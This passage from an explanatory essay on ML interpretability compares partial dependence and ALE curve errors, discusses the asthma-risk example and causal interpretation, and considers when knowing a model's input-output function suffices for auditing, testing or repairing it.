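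| Method | Cases | Mean squared error | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 1,250 | 0.301 | 0.289 | 0.012 |
| Partial dependence | 10,000 | 0.180 | 0.176 | 0.004 |
| ALE | 1,250 | 0.047 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| ALE | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The true line has a variance of about 1, so an error of 0.301 is large. Almost all of it is bias, so retraining on a new sample would give a similar wrong curve. A likely cause is the unrealistic combinations of inputs that partial dependence creates. A tuned GAM with a pair term had an error of only 0.009 with 1,250 cases, though its form suited this formula unusually well.

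Heiß and colleagues usually got better curves from the larger training set than from a small held-out set. In theory, computing a curve from the training data could add bias, because the model has already adapted to those cases, but they found this effect negligible, even for overfitted models.

A model could have none of the four errors and still give dangerous advice about patients with asthma. Heiß and colleagues define the true function as the average outcome among cases with given inputs, and in the invented example that average is a 5% death rate for patients with asthma. Woodward's account instead requires knowing what would happen if someone intervened. Finding that out takes an experiment or assumptions about what causes what, and a better-fitting curve can't replace either.

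### When the function is enough

For many purposes, though, the function is enough. An auditor checking whether a credit model gives lower scores to older applicants needs to know how the scores change with age. Whether the network computes that change with sines or a lookup table doesn't affect the finding. Nor does it matter to someone predicting the model's decisions, as long as the inputs stay within the tested range.

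Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, take a similar view of networks that physicists train to replace slow simulations. Such a network can remain largely a black box if it reproduces the simulation accurately. Its users still need to know where it works and fails, which they can learn by testing it under different conditions.

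Testing works best when there are few possible inputs. Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 input pairs, so anyone can check them all without knowing whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Most models accept too many inputs to check them all, but knowing how a model computes its outputs can suggest where it might fail. For example, if a Pizza network has too few circles, one would test pairs of numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

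The function also exposed the asthma problem. The rule correctly described the pattern the model had learned, and doctors could question it because it was readable. They could do this without knowing how a neural network would compute the same pattern, though they needed medical knowledge that was not in the model.

Repairing a model usually takes more than a description of its function. Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, stress the value of editing a model as well as understanding it. When a GAM makes the predictions, an expert can change the asthma term directly. Changing the same term in a surrogate does not change the network it describes, so someone would have to retrain the network or alter its internal computation.
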